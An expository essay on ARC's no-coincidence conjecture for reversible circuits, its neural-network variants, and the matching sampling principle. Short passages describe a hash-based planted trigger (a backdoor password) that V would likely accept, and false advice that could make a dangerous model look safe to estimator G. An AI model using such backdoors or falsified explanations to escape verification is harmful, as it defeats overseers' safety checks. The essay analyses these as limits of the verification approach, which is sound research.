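Treat a random reversible circuit as a random shuffle. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each produces a hit with probability 2⁻ⁿ, almost independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10, there are about a million such inputs and we expect 1,024 hits. The chance of no hits is e^(−1,024), or about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵, which is 1,477 bits of surprise. The true proportion of circuits with the property is larger than this, because some, like the circuit of NOTs, have it by design. ARC argues that when a circuit has a property this unlikely to arise by chance, something in its structure probably accounts for it.

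But there are also a great many circuits, and with enough of them some could have the property by luck. ARC's post doesn't make this comparison, so the following count is an addition to its argument. In ARC's family of random circuits, choosing a gate takes log₂ 40,320 ≈ 15.3 bits, and arranging the 3n wires in a layer takes at most log₂((3n)!) bits. A whole circuit therefore takes at most

n² × (15.3n + log₂((3n)!)) bits.

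We can compare this with the surprise of the property, which is 2ⁿ × log₂ e ≈ 1.443 × 2ⁿ bits:

| n | Bits to specify a circuit, at most | Bits of surprise if the property holds by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26,100 | 1,480 |
| 14 | 75,300 | 23,600 |
| 16 | 114,600 | 94,500 |
| 17 | 138,700 | 189,100 |
| 20 | 231,200 | 1,512,800 |

At n = 10, there may be about 2^26,100 circuits, so a huge number of them would have the property by luck, even though the odds for each are 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. At n = 17, the expected number of lucky circuits is below 2^(−50,000), and it shrinks rapidly after that. So from about n = 17, we should expect every circuit with the property to have a reason for it. The count is an upper bound, because it treats circuits as different even if only the order of the gates listed in a layer, or of the wires listed for a gate, differs. Without these duplicates, we should expect no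 lucky circuits from n = 16. The lucky circuits at smaller n don't affect the conjecture, because V can check every case up to n = 16 by brute force. That takes at most 2³² inputs, and a fixed amount of work doesn't affect whether V runs in polynomial time.

Even at n = 10, circuits with the property usually have it because of their structure rather than by luck. Of the 40,320 possible gates, 3,456 pass on the value of a given wire, either unchanged or flipped, so a random gate does so with probability 3/35. The value has to survive 100 layers and come out as a 1 in the right place. The chance of this for one wire is about 2^(−357), more than 2^1,100 times the chance of having the property by luck. A circuit picked at random from those with the property would therefore almost certainly have a structure at least this simple. ARC's limited experiments are consistent with this. When its researchers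 randomly generated small reversible circuits with the property, they could immediately see the reason by looking at the circuit.

A single hit in a sample proves that a circuit lacks the property, but finding no hits proves very little. In a typical random circuit, only one in 2ⁿ of the relevant inputs is a hit. At n = 100, a trillion samples would find one with probability around 10⁻¹⁸, so the samples would almost certainly look the same whether or not the circuit had the property. A circuit could also have just one hit among all 2²ⁿ relevant inputs. The Alignment Research Center accepts that someone may still find a clever checker that relies on sampling and trivialises the conjecture, in which case it would want to revise the statement.

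### Patterns that hold by chance

One objection to the principle is that many mathematical patterns hold for a long time and then break. A reader of ARC's post gave the example of Skewes's number. A standard formula for the number of primes up to x gives too high an answer for every x that anyone has checked, but it gives too low an answer for some larger x, and the first known place where this happens is near 10³¹⁶. Some true statements also have only astronomically long proofs. The reader argued that, given both facts, it would be an enormous coincidence if every striking pattern had a manageable reason behind it.

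Skewes's number only weakly supports the objection, because there is a reason the formula tends to be too high. It approximates a count that includes the squares of primes, each counted as half, and the primes alone usually number fewer. The same correction explains Chebyshev's bias. Arbitrary programs support the objection better. Suppose someone picks a program 15,000 bits long and runs it for 15,000 steps without it stopping. It may never stop, and there may be no reason for this simpler than the program's own behaviour.

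Hilton's reply is that we have to count coincidences against the bits it takes to specify them. Ten bits can specify 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of happening, we expect about ten of them to happen, and none of those ten needs an explanation. The principle applies when it takes k bits to pick out a case and the coincidence has a probability far below 2⁻ᵏ. On this view, the copied digits of π need no explanation, because it takes k bits to specify digits whose match has probability 2⁻ᵏ. The program that doesn't stop needs none either, because it is one of 2^15,000 programs, many of which must run for a very long time. ARC chose the property P so that no circuit should have it by chance, and the count of circuits above confirms this from about n = 17.

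The conjecture could be false because any formal language for reasons has limits, just as any formal system of proof does. Some circuits might have the property because of a fact that the language can't express briefly. Counting bits makes it very unlikely that a large circuit has the property by luck, but it doesn't show that every cause of the property fits into a polynomial amount of advice. V does have an advantage over a proof checker, because it only has to detect structure that could produce the property and need not confirm that it does. It isn't known whether this is enough, and Neyman reports that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

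### Versions for neural networks

ARC studies circuits because it is interested in neural networks. A trained network makes far better predictions on its training data than a random one, and ARC expects that this, too, has a structural reason. To state a conjecture about networks, we need to know what a network does by chance, when its weights are random. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) works this out for very wide networks.

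They consider an MLP with n neurons in every layer, no biases, and weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0. They scale the weights so that the typical size of a neuron's input stays the same from layer to layer. Now feed the network two different inputs and let k be the correlation, over the random weights, between the values that one neuron receives on them. If k is close to 1, the network barely distinguishes the two inputs, and if k is close to 0, it treats them as unrelated. In a very wide network, one layer changes k into

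c(k) = w₀ + w₁k + w₂k² + w₃k³ + …

The coefficients w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on are never negative and add up to 1. They depend only on the activation function σ, the nonlinear function that each neuron applies. For z normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1,

w₀ = (average of σ(z))² / (average of σ(z)²).

Two uncorrelated inputs stay uncorrelated if the average of σ(z) is 0, because then w₀ = 0. Otherwise, every layer makes them partly correlated again. Dunbar and Aaronson show that, for any starting correlation strictly between −1 and 1, the correlation shrinks to 0 exponentially fast in the depth exactly when σ is nonlinear and its average is 0.

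ReLU fails this test because it is never negative. The average of ReLU(z) is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40 and the average of its square is 1/2, so w₀ = 1/π ≈ 0.32. Two inputs that start out uncorrelated have a correlation of 0.32 after one step, then 0.49, 0.60 and 0.68, rising towards 1. A deep random ReLU network therefore gives almost the same output for all inputs of the same size, much as random Boolean circuits collapse. GeLU, a smoothed ReLU used in many language models, goes slightly below zero, but its average is still about 0.28, so it fails too.

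Subtracting 0.40 from ReLU's output fixes the problem. With this shift, a correlation that starts at 0.5 falls to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29 in successive layers, and eventually shrinks by about a quarter per layer. The function tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, needs no shift because its positive and negative values cancel out.

These results are weaker than the ones for circuits. They rely on an approximation that ignores small effects of finite width, and for networks of reasonable size they show only that the dependence between outputs is polynomially small in n. For random reversible circuits, the dependence is exponentially small, according to a proof by Gay and colleagues (2025) that Dunbar and Aaronson cite. A network might need to be exponentially wide to match that bound. The theorem also covers only a fixed set of inputs, whereas a no-coincidence conjecture concerns exponentially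 many inputs at once.

Dunbar and Aaronson propose a conjecture with the same structure as ARC's. The network has n inputs, n outputs and n neurons in each layer, uses tanh, and has a depth proportional to log n. Its property P is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of 1s and −1s gives an all-negative output. The conjecture says that some polynomial-time V accepts every network with the property when given suitable advice of polynomial length, and that for 99% of random networks no advice makes V accept. They take no position on whether this is true.

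As worded, the conjecture has a problem that their paper doesn't mention. Each output number is negative with probability 1/2, so all n are negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ inputs, so we expect exactly one such output, and if the outputs are nearly independent, the chance of none is about 1/e. (Flipping the sign of an input flips the sign of every output, so inputs come in pairs, but the estimate is still 1/e.) About 37% of random networks would then have the property by chance. V would have to accept all of them and could not reject 99%, so the conjecture would be false for a reason unrelated to explanations. ARC's version would have had the same problem with 2n wires instead of 3n. Checking only half of the outputs would repair the conjecture, because it reduces the chance of the property to about e^(−2^(n/2)).

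Even a repaired version would fall well short of the slogan about networks. Dunbar and Aaronson use random networks as a baseline for what happens by chance, and nobody trains a network to have the artificial property they study. They suggest that if the conjecture is false, we should expect inscrutable circuits inside AI models. That goes further than the conjecture does, because V has to accept every network with the property, so a few peculiar networks that training would never produce could make the conjecture false.

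A reader of ARC's post sketched a version closer to what ARC cares about. It uses a program that generates random text with enough regularity to be much more predictable than random characters. P(T) is the property that a transformer T has a low average loss, or prediction error, on this text. As usual, every T with the property must have polynomial-length advice that makes a deterministic, polynomial-time V accept, and 99% of random transformers must have no such advice.

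V may be able to get by with testing T on sampled inputs, because sampling estimates averages well. The reader objected that T may do badly on a few inputs and still have a low average loss, but a larger test set would address this. There are at most 2ᴺ transformers whose weights take up N bits, so a random test set with many times N examples would, with overwhelming probability, give nearly the right average for all of them at once, provided the loss on a single example can't be enormous. V could use one such test set for every transformer of a given size, without advice. V is deterministic, so it would have to generate the test set by a fixed rule, but theorists generally expect that suitable pseudorandom examples would do.

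ARC found the same weakness in its version with circuits that always output 1. The sketch concerns the right coincidence, but a checker could satisfy it by measuring the loss without explaining it. To rule this out, a conjecture about trained networks would need either a property too rare for sampling to detect, such as never failing on any of exponentially many inputs, or a limit on V's running time that makes sampling too slow.

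## Can a checker for defeasible arguments exist?

A checker is complete if, for every true claim, some advice makes the checker accept it. A checker is sound if no advice makes it accept a false claim. A proof checker for mathematics is sound. ARC's conjecture allows its checker V to accept some false claims so that V can be complete.

### Short certificates

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems that have a complete and sound checker, where the checker runs in polynomial time and the advice has polynomial length. Hemaspaandra, in *All Superlinear Inverse Schemes are coNP-Hard*, gives the formal definition. A set L is in NP if there are a polynomial-time program V and a polynomial q such that

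x is in L exactly when V accepts (x, y) for some string y of length q(|x|).

Circuit satisfiability is the standard example. The question is whether any input makes a Boolean circuit D output 1. If one does, that input is the advice, and the checker runs D on it once.

The opposite question is whether D is unsatisfiable, meaning that it outputs 0 on every input. Here a "no" answer has a short certificate, namely any input on which D outputs 1. Problems of this type make up the class coNP. Nobody knows how to give every unsatisfiable circuit a short certificate, and most complexity theorists think it is impossible, or equivalently that NP and coNP are different classes.

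The property P in ARC's conjecture is also in coNP. A circuit has P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. A hit, meaning an input where both end in n zeros, is a short certificate that the circuit lacks P.

ARC has considered checkers with less soundness than a proof checker, and also estimators that do no checking at all:

| | When the claim is true | When the claim is false | What the user relies on |
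|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Accepts if someone supplies a proof, which may be too long to write down | Never accepts | The proof |
| V in ARC's conjecture | Accepts, given the right short advice | May accept, but no advice works for 99% of random circuits | The rarity of accepted circuits |
| Estimator that trusts its advice | Accurate if the advice is accurate | Misled if the advice is misleading | Whoever wrote the advice |

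### Why P is hard to certify

To show that a sound V is too much to ask for, ARC translates unsatisfiability into P. Let D be a Boolean circuit with n inputs and one output. Divide the 3n wires of a reversible circuit into three blocks x, y and z of n bits each, and define

C′(x, y, z) = (x, y, z) if D(x) = 1,
C′(x, y, z) = (x, y, NOT z) if D(x) = 0.

C′ is reversible because x comes out unchanged. Applying C′ a second time therefore makes the same choice and restores z.

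Only inputs with z = 00…0 matter for P. If D(x) = 1, such an input comes out unchanged and still ends in n zeros, so it is a hit. If D(x) = 0, the output ends in n ones, so the input is not a hit. C′ therefore has P exactly when D is unsatisfiable. For example, let n = 2. If D is x₁ AND x₂, the input 11 00 00 is a hit, so C′ lacks P. If D is x₁ AND (NOT x₁), every input that ends in 00 gives an output that ends in 11, so C′ has P.

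In its footnote on this construction, the Alignment Research Center writes that P(C′) is true if and only if the circuit is satisfiable, but this should be "unsatisfiable". The conclusion that P is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in coNP, is still right, but it depends on the corrected version. The condition as written would show that P is NP-hard instead.

C′ has to be built from small reversible gates, and computing D(x) takes spare wires for intermediate results. The z wires can hold these results, since they start at zero on every input that matters to P. The circuit computes D(x) there, flips one z wire if the answer is 0, and then undoes everything except that flip. If there are too few z wires, we can add unused inputs to D until there are enough. The resulting circuit may differ from C′ on other inputs, but P doesn't depend on them.

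Other questions about reversible circuits are just as hard. *StoqMA meets distribution testing* (2020) proves that checking whether two reversible circuits compute the same function is coNP-complete.

Now suppose that V never accepted a circuit without P. We could then certify that D is unsatisfiable by translating it into C′ and supplying the advice that makes V accept C′. Every problem in coNP translates into unsatisfiability, so all of coNP would have short certificates and would belong to NP. Swapping "yes" and "no" shows that NP would also be contained in coNP, so the two classes would be equal. Conversely, if NP = coNP, then P has a complete and sound checker by definition, so an error-free V exists exactly when NP = coNP.

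The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes this error-free version as changing 99% to 100% in the conjecture. A reader pointed out that this can't be taken literally, because a few random circuits have P, and V must accept them. The percentage should apply to random circuits without P. ARC is happy with either wording, because it expects circuits with P to be extremely rare. If they weren't, P would not be an outrageous coincidence, and ARC says it would probably have to abandon the conjecture.

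### What V gains from the one percent

Almost all random objects look random, but a few don't. A random string of ten million bits almost certainly has between 49.9% and 50.1% zeros, yet one of the possible strings is all zeros. An error-free V would have to be right about every such exception. ARC's V can accept unusual circuits without further checks, such as those with an unusual proportion of some type of gate, because very few random circuits are like this.

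Because of this leniency, the proof that P is coNP-hard gives no reason to think that ARC's weaker V is impossible. All the circuits C′ in the reduction leave the y wires alone, and almost no random circuit does that. V can therefore accept every C′, whether or not D is satisfiable, and use almost none of its 1% allowance. The hard case for V is a circuit that has P but looks random until someone points out its structure.

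False acceptances are also unavoidable. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a reversible circuit that does nothing with its first n bits and has no discernible structure on the other 2n. Only those 2n bits affect whether an input is a hit, so the circuit behaves like a random one on 2n wires, which has P about 37% of the time.

The 37% of these circuits that have P have no further reason for it, and nobody knows of short evidence that would separate them from the other 63%. Since V must accept the circuits that have P, it has to treat "the first n bits are left alone" as sufficient, and so accept the ones without P as well. This barely raises the fraction of random circuits that V accepts, because very few random circuits leave the first n bits alone. At n = 10, at least four of the ten gates in each of the 100 layers touch an idle wire, and each gate preserves a given wire's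 value with probability at most 3/35. The chance that all of these gates preserve the idle wires' values is below 2^(−1,400).

ARC's example has a stronger variant, which its post doesn't discuss. Suppose n = 100 and a circuit leaves only 90 wires alone. There are 2¹¹⁰ relevant cases, and each is a hit with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so we expect 1,024 hits. The chance of none is about 2^(−1,477), the same as for a random circuit at n = 10. But there are more than 2^10,000,000 such circuits, because each has 10,000 layers with about 70 free gates per layer, so a vast number of them must have P by luck. V has to accept these, and unless some short evidence singles them out, it also has to accept all the others, nearly all of which would lack P.

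An acceptance can therefore be very weak evidence for P. A heuristic estimator given the same facts about these circuits would return 37% in ARC's example and almost zero in the variant, while V accepts in both.

### Why a generator of counterexamples fails

Refuting the conjecture would require showing that every polynomial-time V fails. An obvious plan is to write a program that produces circuits which have P but look random. It could start from the circuit that applies NOT to every wire, then repeatedly replace a few randomly chosen neighbouring gates with different gates that compute the same function. After enough replacements, the original design might be impossible to recognise.

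This plan can't work if the program runs in polynomial time, however well it disguises its circuits. The program's random bits, called the seed, determine its output, so the seed can serve as the advice. V runs the program on the seed and accepts if the output is the circuit in question. The seed is short because the program can read only polynomially many bits, and V is sound because the program produces only circuits with P.

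A single V can handle many generators at once if the advice also includes the generator's text and a proof that its outputs always have P. A reader of the Alignment Research Center's post argued more broadly that no proven counterexample can exist. To show that an infinite family of circuits defeats V, one would have to prove that every member has P, and V could accept that finite proof as advice for each member. The argument has a gap, because V must also confirm that the circuit belongs to the family. If a program finds the members by a search that takes exponential time, V can't repeat the search.

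Neyman replied that the reader's argument covers only constructive proofs. Someone might prove that for every V there is a circuit with P that V never accepts, without being able to name one. Mathematics has many such proofs. For example, counting shows that most functions from n bits to one bit need enormous circuits, because there are far more functions than small circuits, yet finding a specific one is very hard. A similar count wouldn't refute ARC's conjecture. The advice can be longer than the circuit, so there are enough advice strings to give each circuit its own. A refutation would have to use the limit on V's running time.

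If NP = coNP, an error-free V exists and the conjecture is true, as long as fewer than 1% of random circuits have P. Refuting the conjecture would therefore prove that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP, where P now stands for the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Whether P ≠ NP is one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so a refutation that assumes some other unproved conjecture looks more attainable.

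### Shrinking the one percent

Glauber De Bona, in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), argues that if V can reject 99% of random circuits without P, then under one extra assumption another checker can reject any share of them below 100%.

Call a circuit a mistake if V accepts it although it lacks P. A mistake has a short certificate, made up of the advice that V accepted and a hit. Recognising mistakes is therefore a problem in NP. Recognising circuits without P is as hard as any problem in NP, so there is an efficient translation f such that

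C is a mistake exactly when f(C) lacks P.

De Bona's new checker accepts C only if V accepts both C and f(C), each with its own advice. It is still complete, because if C has P, it isn't a mistake, so f(C) also has P and V accepts both. If C is a mistake, f(C) lacks P, so V should usually reject f(C). If V were wrong about f(C) only 1% of the time, the share of mistakes would fall from 1% to 0.01%.

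But f(C) is not a random circuit, and V's guarantee covers only random circuits. The translation could turn every mistake into another circuit that V wrongly accepts. This could happen with ARC's own reduction, because all its outputs leave the y wires alone, and V may well accept every circuit that does. De Bona therefore adds an assumption called Reduction-Regularity, which says that, for some fixed δ above zero, one can always choose f so that V rejects at least a share δ of the translated circuits without P. He argues that chaining several translations would probably remove whatever structure the mistakes had in common.

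Under this assumption, repeating the step m times leaves a share of mistakes of at most

1% × (1 − δ)^m.

With δ = 0.1, it takes 88 rounds to get the share of mistakes below one in a million. Each round also makes the checker slower. If f takes quadratic time, the exponent in the bound on the running time doubles every round, so 88 rounds multiply it by 2⁸⁸. The running time is still polynomial, but in general it may grow exponentially in 1/ε, where ε is the share of mistakes we allow.

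Hilton found the stronger conjecture plausible with costs that grow this fast, but he didn't see why Reduction-Regularity should be true. Neyman was undecided about the assumption. His doubts concerned a stronger form of it, from which De Bona thought he could derive a cost proportional to log(1/ε). There are only 2ᴺ circuits of a given size, where N is polynomial in n, so with ε just below 2⁻ᴺ no mistakes would remain and log(1/ε) would still be polynomial. The conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP, and Neyman thinks it unlikely that anyone could show this equivalence so easily. De Bona agreed that his estimate relied on the optimistic premise that f's running time stays within a fixed polynomial however many rounds there are.

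Neyman guesses that V could reject all but an exponentially small share of random circuits, or any share 1 − ε if its running time or advice may grow with 1/ε. He calls the 99% figure a lazy way to avoid these details. De Bona is inclined to think the conjecture is false.

### True but unprovable

If the conjecture is true, the Alignment Research Center expects it to be independent of ZFC, meaning that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute it. A proof would have to show that some V accepts every circuit with P, and so rule out circuits that have P by luck, with no structure for the advice to describe. Counting circuits suggests that lucky ones are extremely unlikely once n is large, but it doesn't prove that there are none, and the same problem arises with the digits of π.

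A statement may be true even if no one can prove it. If a particular V with fixed polynomial limits on its running time and advice length fails, it fails at some n, either because it rejects a circuit with P on all allowed advice or because it accepts too many random circuits. A computer could confirm either failure by brute force, and the record of the computation would be a proof. So if no proof of failure exists, this V succeeds.

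Hilton points to John Conway's word "probvious" for statements that have a convincing heuristic argument but perhaps no proof. ARC's conjecture would be one of these. ARC thinks finding a particular V that probably works is realistic, and our confidence in that V would then come from the kind of heuristic argument it is meant to check.

ARC acknowledges that the conjecture could also be true for an unsatisfying reason. In one simple candidate, which its post doesn't mention, V accepts C if the advice is a program that prints C in polynomial time and is at least ten bits shorter than the N bits needed to write down a random circuit. There are fewer than 2^(N−9) such programs, so V rejects at least 511 of every 512 random circuits.

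This V also accepts the example circuits with P given so far. If a value survives from an input to an output, each gate on its route is one of 3,456 possible gates instead of 40,320, which saves about 3.5 bits per gate. At n = 10 the route passes through 100 gates and saves about 350 bits, while naming the starting wire takes only five. A circuit with idle wires is shorter to describe for the same reason. But V does not check whether the pattern has anything to do with P, so it would also accept a circuit made of a thousand copies of one gate.

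Whether this V is complete depends on whether every circuit with P has a short description that a program can unpack quickly. Because circuits with P are rare, each has a short description, such as "the 5,000th circuit with P in alphabetical order", but unpacking that description could take exponential time. The randomly rewritten circuit of NOTs may be a hard case, since the record of the replacements can be longer than the circuit. The Alignment Research Center has since suggested that structure in a program should always make it possible to compress the program efficiently, which is one possible basis for estimating what programs do.

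### From a checker to trust in a network

ARC formulated the conjecture to make its belief in explanations precise. It says that its overall agenda depends at least partly on its belief in the conjecture, though by 2025 it had not worked on the conjecture directly for some time. Even if the conjecture is true, trusting an explanation of a real network requires several further premises.

1. A suitable V exists for reversible circuits. This is the conjecture itself.

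2. Something similar holds for trained networks and the behaviour we care about. The conjecture doesn't imply this. Evidence against it would probably count for more than evidence in its favour. ARC says that if the conjecture is false, it may lose faith in explaining networks and change direction, whereas a proof that relied on compression alone would do little to support the agenda.

3. We can find V. The conjecture is only a claim that V exists. One could imagine a proof that derives a contradiction from the assumption that there is no such V, which would leave us with nothing to run.

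4. Someone can find the advice. The prime factors of a 600-digit number are short and easy to check, but nobody knows how to find them in a reasonable time. Explanations of networks could be the same. This is the second of the bets on which Christiano bases ARC's programme, and he rates its chances below even.

5. An acceptance tells us something about the network in question. V's guarantee covers 99% of random circuits, but a trained network is the result of a long search, and an attacker could choose a circuit precisely because V is wrong about it.

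A planted trigger illustrates the last problem. Let H be a hash function that turns n bits into 2n bits, and let t be a target string of 2n bits. Define D(x) to be 1 if H(x) = t and 0 otherwise, and build C′ from D as before. If t is random, the chance that any x hashes to t is at most 2⁻ⁿ, so C′ almost certainly has P and V must accept it. Suppose instead that an attacker picks a secret password s and sets t = H(s). Then C′ lacks P, because D(s) = 1. To reject this circuit but accept the others, V would need short evidence, for each random t, that no input hashes to t. Nobody knows what such evidence could be for a good hash function.

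V would therefore presumably accept the attacker's circuit. This doesn't violate the conjecture, because such circuits are vanishingly rare among random circuits. A default heuristic estimate fails in the same way, since it treats t as random unless an argument reveals the password.

Even if all five premises held, V could only check a claim that someone has stated formally. ARC's list of what its plan needs also includes a way to handle real-world inputs, such as the questions people ask ChatGPT, and a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs as good or bad.

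### Advice that nobody checks

In its later work, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) dropped the requirement that a program be able to check the advice. It now pairs the program that trains a network with an explaining program, which observes the training and writes the advice as it goes. An estimator G uses the advice to estimate the network's average output without checking that the advice is true.

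ARC's main reason is that it wants a guarantee of accuracy on average over the random choices made in training. If the explaining program and G together achieve that, the user gets accurate estimates even if G can't verify anything.

ARC also argues that some useful advice can't be verified with little computation. Suppose a network's output is 0 or 1 and depends on only 1,024 effectively random cases. The average output should be close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.016. Now suppose the training program tries a million sets of weights and keeps the one with the highest average, which will be about 0.58. The explaining program has access to the search, so it can report that the average for these weights is nearly five standard deviations above 0.5. But it has no short proof of this, because the only evidence is the full list of outputs.

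If G ignored the remark, it could do worse than sampling. With time for 100 runs, it would compute 100 of the 1,024 cases and assume the rest average 0.5, for an estimate of about 0.51. That is wrong by 0.07, while 100 random samples have a typical error of 0.05. If G treats the remark as true, its estimate is very close to the true value.

ARC works out how much computation an estimator would need without this trust. Sampling to a relative accuracy of ε takes 1/ε² runs of the network. An estimator that accepts only verifiable advice would need about |θ|/ε² runs, where |θ| is the length of the network's weights in bits.

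The factor |θ| arises if we treat the network as a random function on N equally likely inputs, whose outputs have variance σ². The average output of one such function typically differs from its expected value by a squared error of σ²/N, but the worst of the 2^|θ| settings of the weights has a squared error of about 1.4|θ|σ²/N. The goal is a squared error of at most ε²σ². If N is larger than 1.4|θ|/ε², even the worst setting meets this goal, and G can return the expected value. If N is smaller, G can run the network on all N inputs, which takes at most 1.4|θ|/ε² runs. For a model with a trillion weights, |θ| is more than a trillion, and ARC doesn't expect to be able to do that much extra computation.

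ARC takes the same view when there is no training process to observe and the advice comes with the weights. If the advice may include a report that a brute-force search picked unlucky weights, ARC sees no harm in also allowing a report that an all-knowing oracle picked them.

Observing the training run makes it possible to detect some planted triggers. If the training program chose the password s and computed t from it, the explaining program can record s, and G can use s to verify that the circuit has a hit. But if t arrived with the training data and someone outside keeps the password, the explaining program has no access to s, and G will still treat t as random. The trigger affects only one x in 2ⁿ, so its effect on the average output is negligible, and G can meet ARC's standard of accuracy while missing the trigger.

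G cannot detect false advice. Someone who wanted a dangerous model to look safe could write that its weights came out unusually lucky, and G would lower its estimate. This is worse than the problem of selected arguments, where each individual argument was correct. Users of G would have to trust that the explaining program was well designed, that it ran on the real training record, and that nobody changed the advice afterwards. Rerunning the training and the explaining program from the same random seed would expose a changed record, but for a large model that takes as much computation as training it again.

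## The matching sampling principle

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that a mechanistic estimate of a network's average output, made with suitable advice, can be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of compute. ARC made it the centre of its research in 2025. When an estimator can't check its advice, the principle offers another way to judge an explanation, by the accuracy of the estimates it makes possible.

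ARC had previously tried to define a good explanation in terms of bits of surprise. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, recalls that this led to some progress, but that ARC found it hard to say exactly why an explanation had to meet that requirement. Requiring an explanation to predict as well as sampling does is easy to justify, because it is unclear what use an explanation would be if it couldn't. ARC adds that it used to have no benchmark for deciding when a method was good enough.

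ARC compares an estimator with sampling by the mean squared error each achieves with the same amount of compute. It usually measures compute in floating-point operations, because this count depends little on how well the code is written. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) uses this count but notes that, although almost all of its method's operations are matrix multiplications, as in sampling, the few others take up most of the running time.

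### The first version and its flaw

Let M be an architecture, such as an MLP of a certain size, and θ its weights. M_θ turns an input x of n random bits into a number, and we want its average output, E[M_θ]. This setup also covers pictures and text, because M can begin with a generative model that produces them from random bits.

In the Alignment Research Center's first attempt, the principle says that for every architecture M there is an estimator G, and for every θ there is an advice string π at most a constant times as long as θ, such that for every ε > 0:

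1. G(θ, π, ε) takes no longer than a constant times 1/ε² runs of M_θ.
2. (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ])² ≤ ε² Var[M_θ].
3. G is mechanistic.

Averaging 1/ε² samples gives an expected squared error of ε² Var[M_θ], so conditions 1 and 2 require G to be at least as accurate as sampling in the same amount of time. With ε = 0.01, G can take as long as about 10,000 runs of M_θ, and its error can be at most 1% of the standard deviation of the outputs.

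G can depend on the architecture but not the weights, and π can depend on the weights but not ε, so a single explanation π has to work at every level of accuracy.

ARC limits the length of π partly because it hopes to learn this explanation while the network trains, so updating π should take no longer than updating θ. It also thinks the limit has no downside, because an object with much more structure than it has bits would be an outrageous coincidence.

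The flaw is that the advice π can contain the answer. If the average output is 0.37, π can be "0.37" and G can print it, which satisfies the limits on time and error but doesn't explain why the average is 0.37.

### Random contexts

ARC's repair is to give M a second input, a context c, and to choose c at random after π has been written. G now has to estimate the average over x for that context, and its error only has to match sampling on average over contexts:

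E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

The other conditions stay the same. Suppose a network plays chess against a fixed opponent, c encodes the starting position, and x supplies both players' random choices. If the output is 1 when the network wins, G has to estimate the network's chance of winning from a random starting position. The overall win rate is little help, and a table of every position's win rate would not fit in the advice. A 100-bit context has about 10³⁰ possible values, a billion billion times the number of weights in a trillion-weight model.

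G can't be expected to succeed on every context c. M might treat c as a program and run it on x, and then G would have to analyse arbitrary programs, however difficult. The advice π couldn't help, because it doesn't depend on c.

A random network is a special case in which all the weights go into c, θ is empty, and there is no advice, since random weights contain no structure that needs pointing out. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* explains that one reason to start with such problems is that they are often easy enough to solve but hard enough to require new methods.

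The tolerance ε is mostly a convenience. Setting ε = 1 gives a weaker principle, in which G may take as long as a few runs of M and its error may be as large as that of a single sample. This principle can be applied to a larger architecture M′ that runs M on m inputs and returns the mean. M′ has the same average as M, 1/m of the variance and m times the running time, so this recovers the original conditions with ε² = 1/m. The two versions are not quite equivalent, because recovering the full principle would require one estimator that works for every m.

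### Training and explaining together

Useful advice may exist without anyone being able to find it. ARC therefore has a "train and explain" version of the principle, in which a training algorithm T turns a random seed s into weights θ = T(s). The seed supplies the initial weights and the random choice of training examples at each step. For every T there must be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into advice, π = E(s), in at most a constant multiple of T's running time. The error, averaged over contexts and seeds, must match that of sampling.

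The earlier version is the limiting case in which T and E have unlimited compute, so T can pick the worst possible weights and E can pick the most helpful advice. ARC expects the principle to hold for any limit in between, including limits on memory. If E takes as long as T, a developer would pay twice as much to train a model. ARC considers this a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

The statement implies that an E exists for each T, but it doesn't include a method for deriving E from T. ARC would still have to design an explainer for gradient descent.

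### What "mechanistic" means

Condition 3 is the only one that rules out sampling. A program that runs M_θ on 1/ε² random inputs meets the time limit and, on average over its random choices, the error limit. Without the word "mechanistic", the principle would be no more than elementary statistics, and ARC has no formal definition of that word.

Loosely, it means what Christiano and colleagues called deductive in 2022. ARC's test case is a network whose advice contains only a simple heuristic argument that the average output is 0. The estimator runs the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would return 1. A mechanistic estimator should return

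100/2ⁿ,

because 100 inputs contribute 1 each and it has no reason to revise its estimate of 0 for the others. With n = 20 this is about 0.0001. If the network does output 1 on every input, ARC believes that there is a short explanation of why, but until the estimator has that explanation it must return the tiny number. Without good advice, then, a mechanistic estimate can be far worse than sampling.

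In 2026 ARC stated the rule as never assuming that any object's unseen behaviour resembles its observed behaviour. This applies to the parts of a network as well as to the whole. If two neurons are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, the estimator is not allowed to conclude that they are correlated in general. The rule also closes the loophole of deriving a complicated object from the weights by legitimate means and then averaging it over 100 samples.

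Choosing inputs at random is allowed, however. ARC's example is the Liouville function λ(i), which is 1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counted with repeats, and −1 otherwise. To estimate its average over the numbers up to 2³⁰, we can presume that λ is equally likely to be 1 or −1 and that its values for different numbers are unrelated, which gives a default estimate of 0. Evaluating λ at m random numbers changes the estimate to the sum of the m values divided by 2³⁰, whereas ordinary sampling would divide the same sum by m.

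If λ does behave like a series of coin flips, the true average is around 2⁻¹⁵, or 0.00003. With m = 1,000, the mechanistic estimate is practically 0, so it is off by about 0.00003, while the sampler is typically off by 0.03, about a thousand times more. The mechanistic estimate could also be very wrong, because it relies on the presumption that the values are unrelated, which nobody has proved. ARC claims that if the presumption is false, some heuristic argument would reveal this and could serve as advice.

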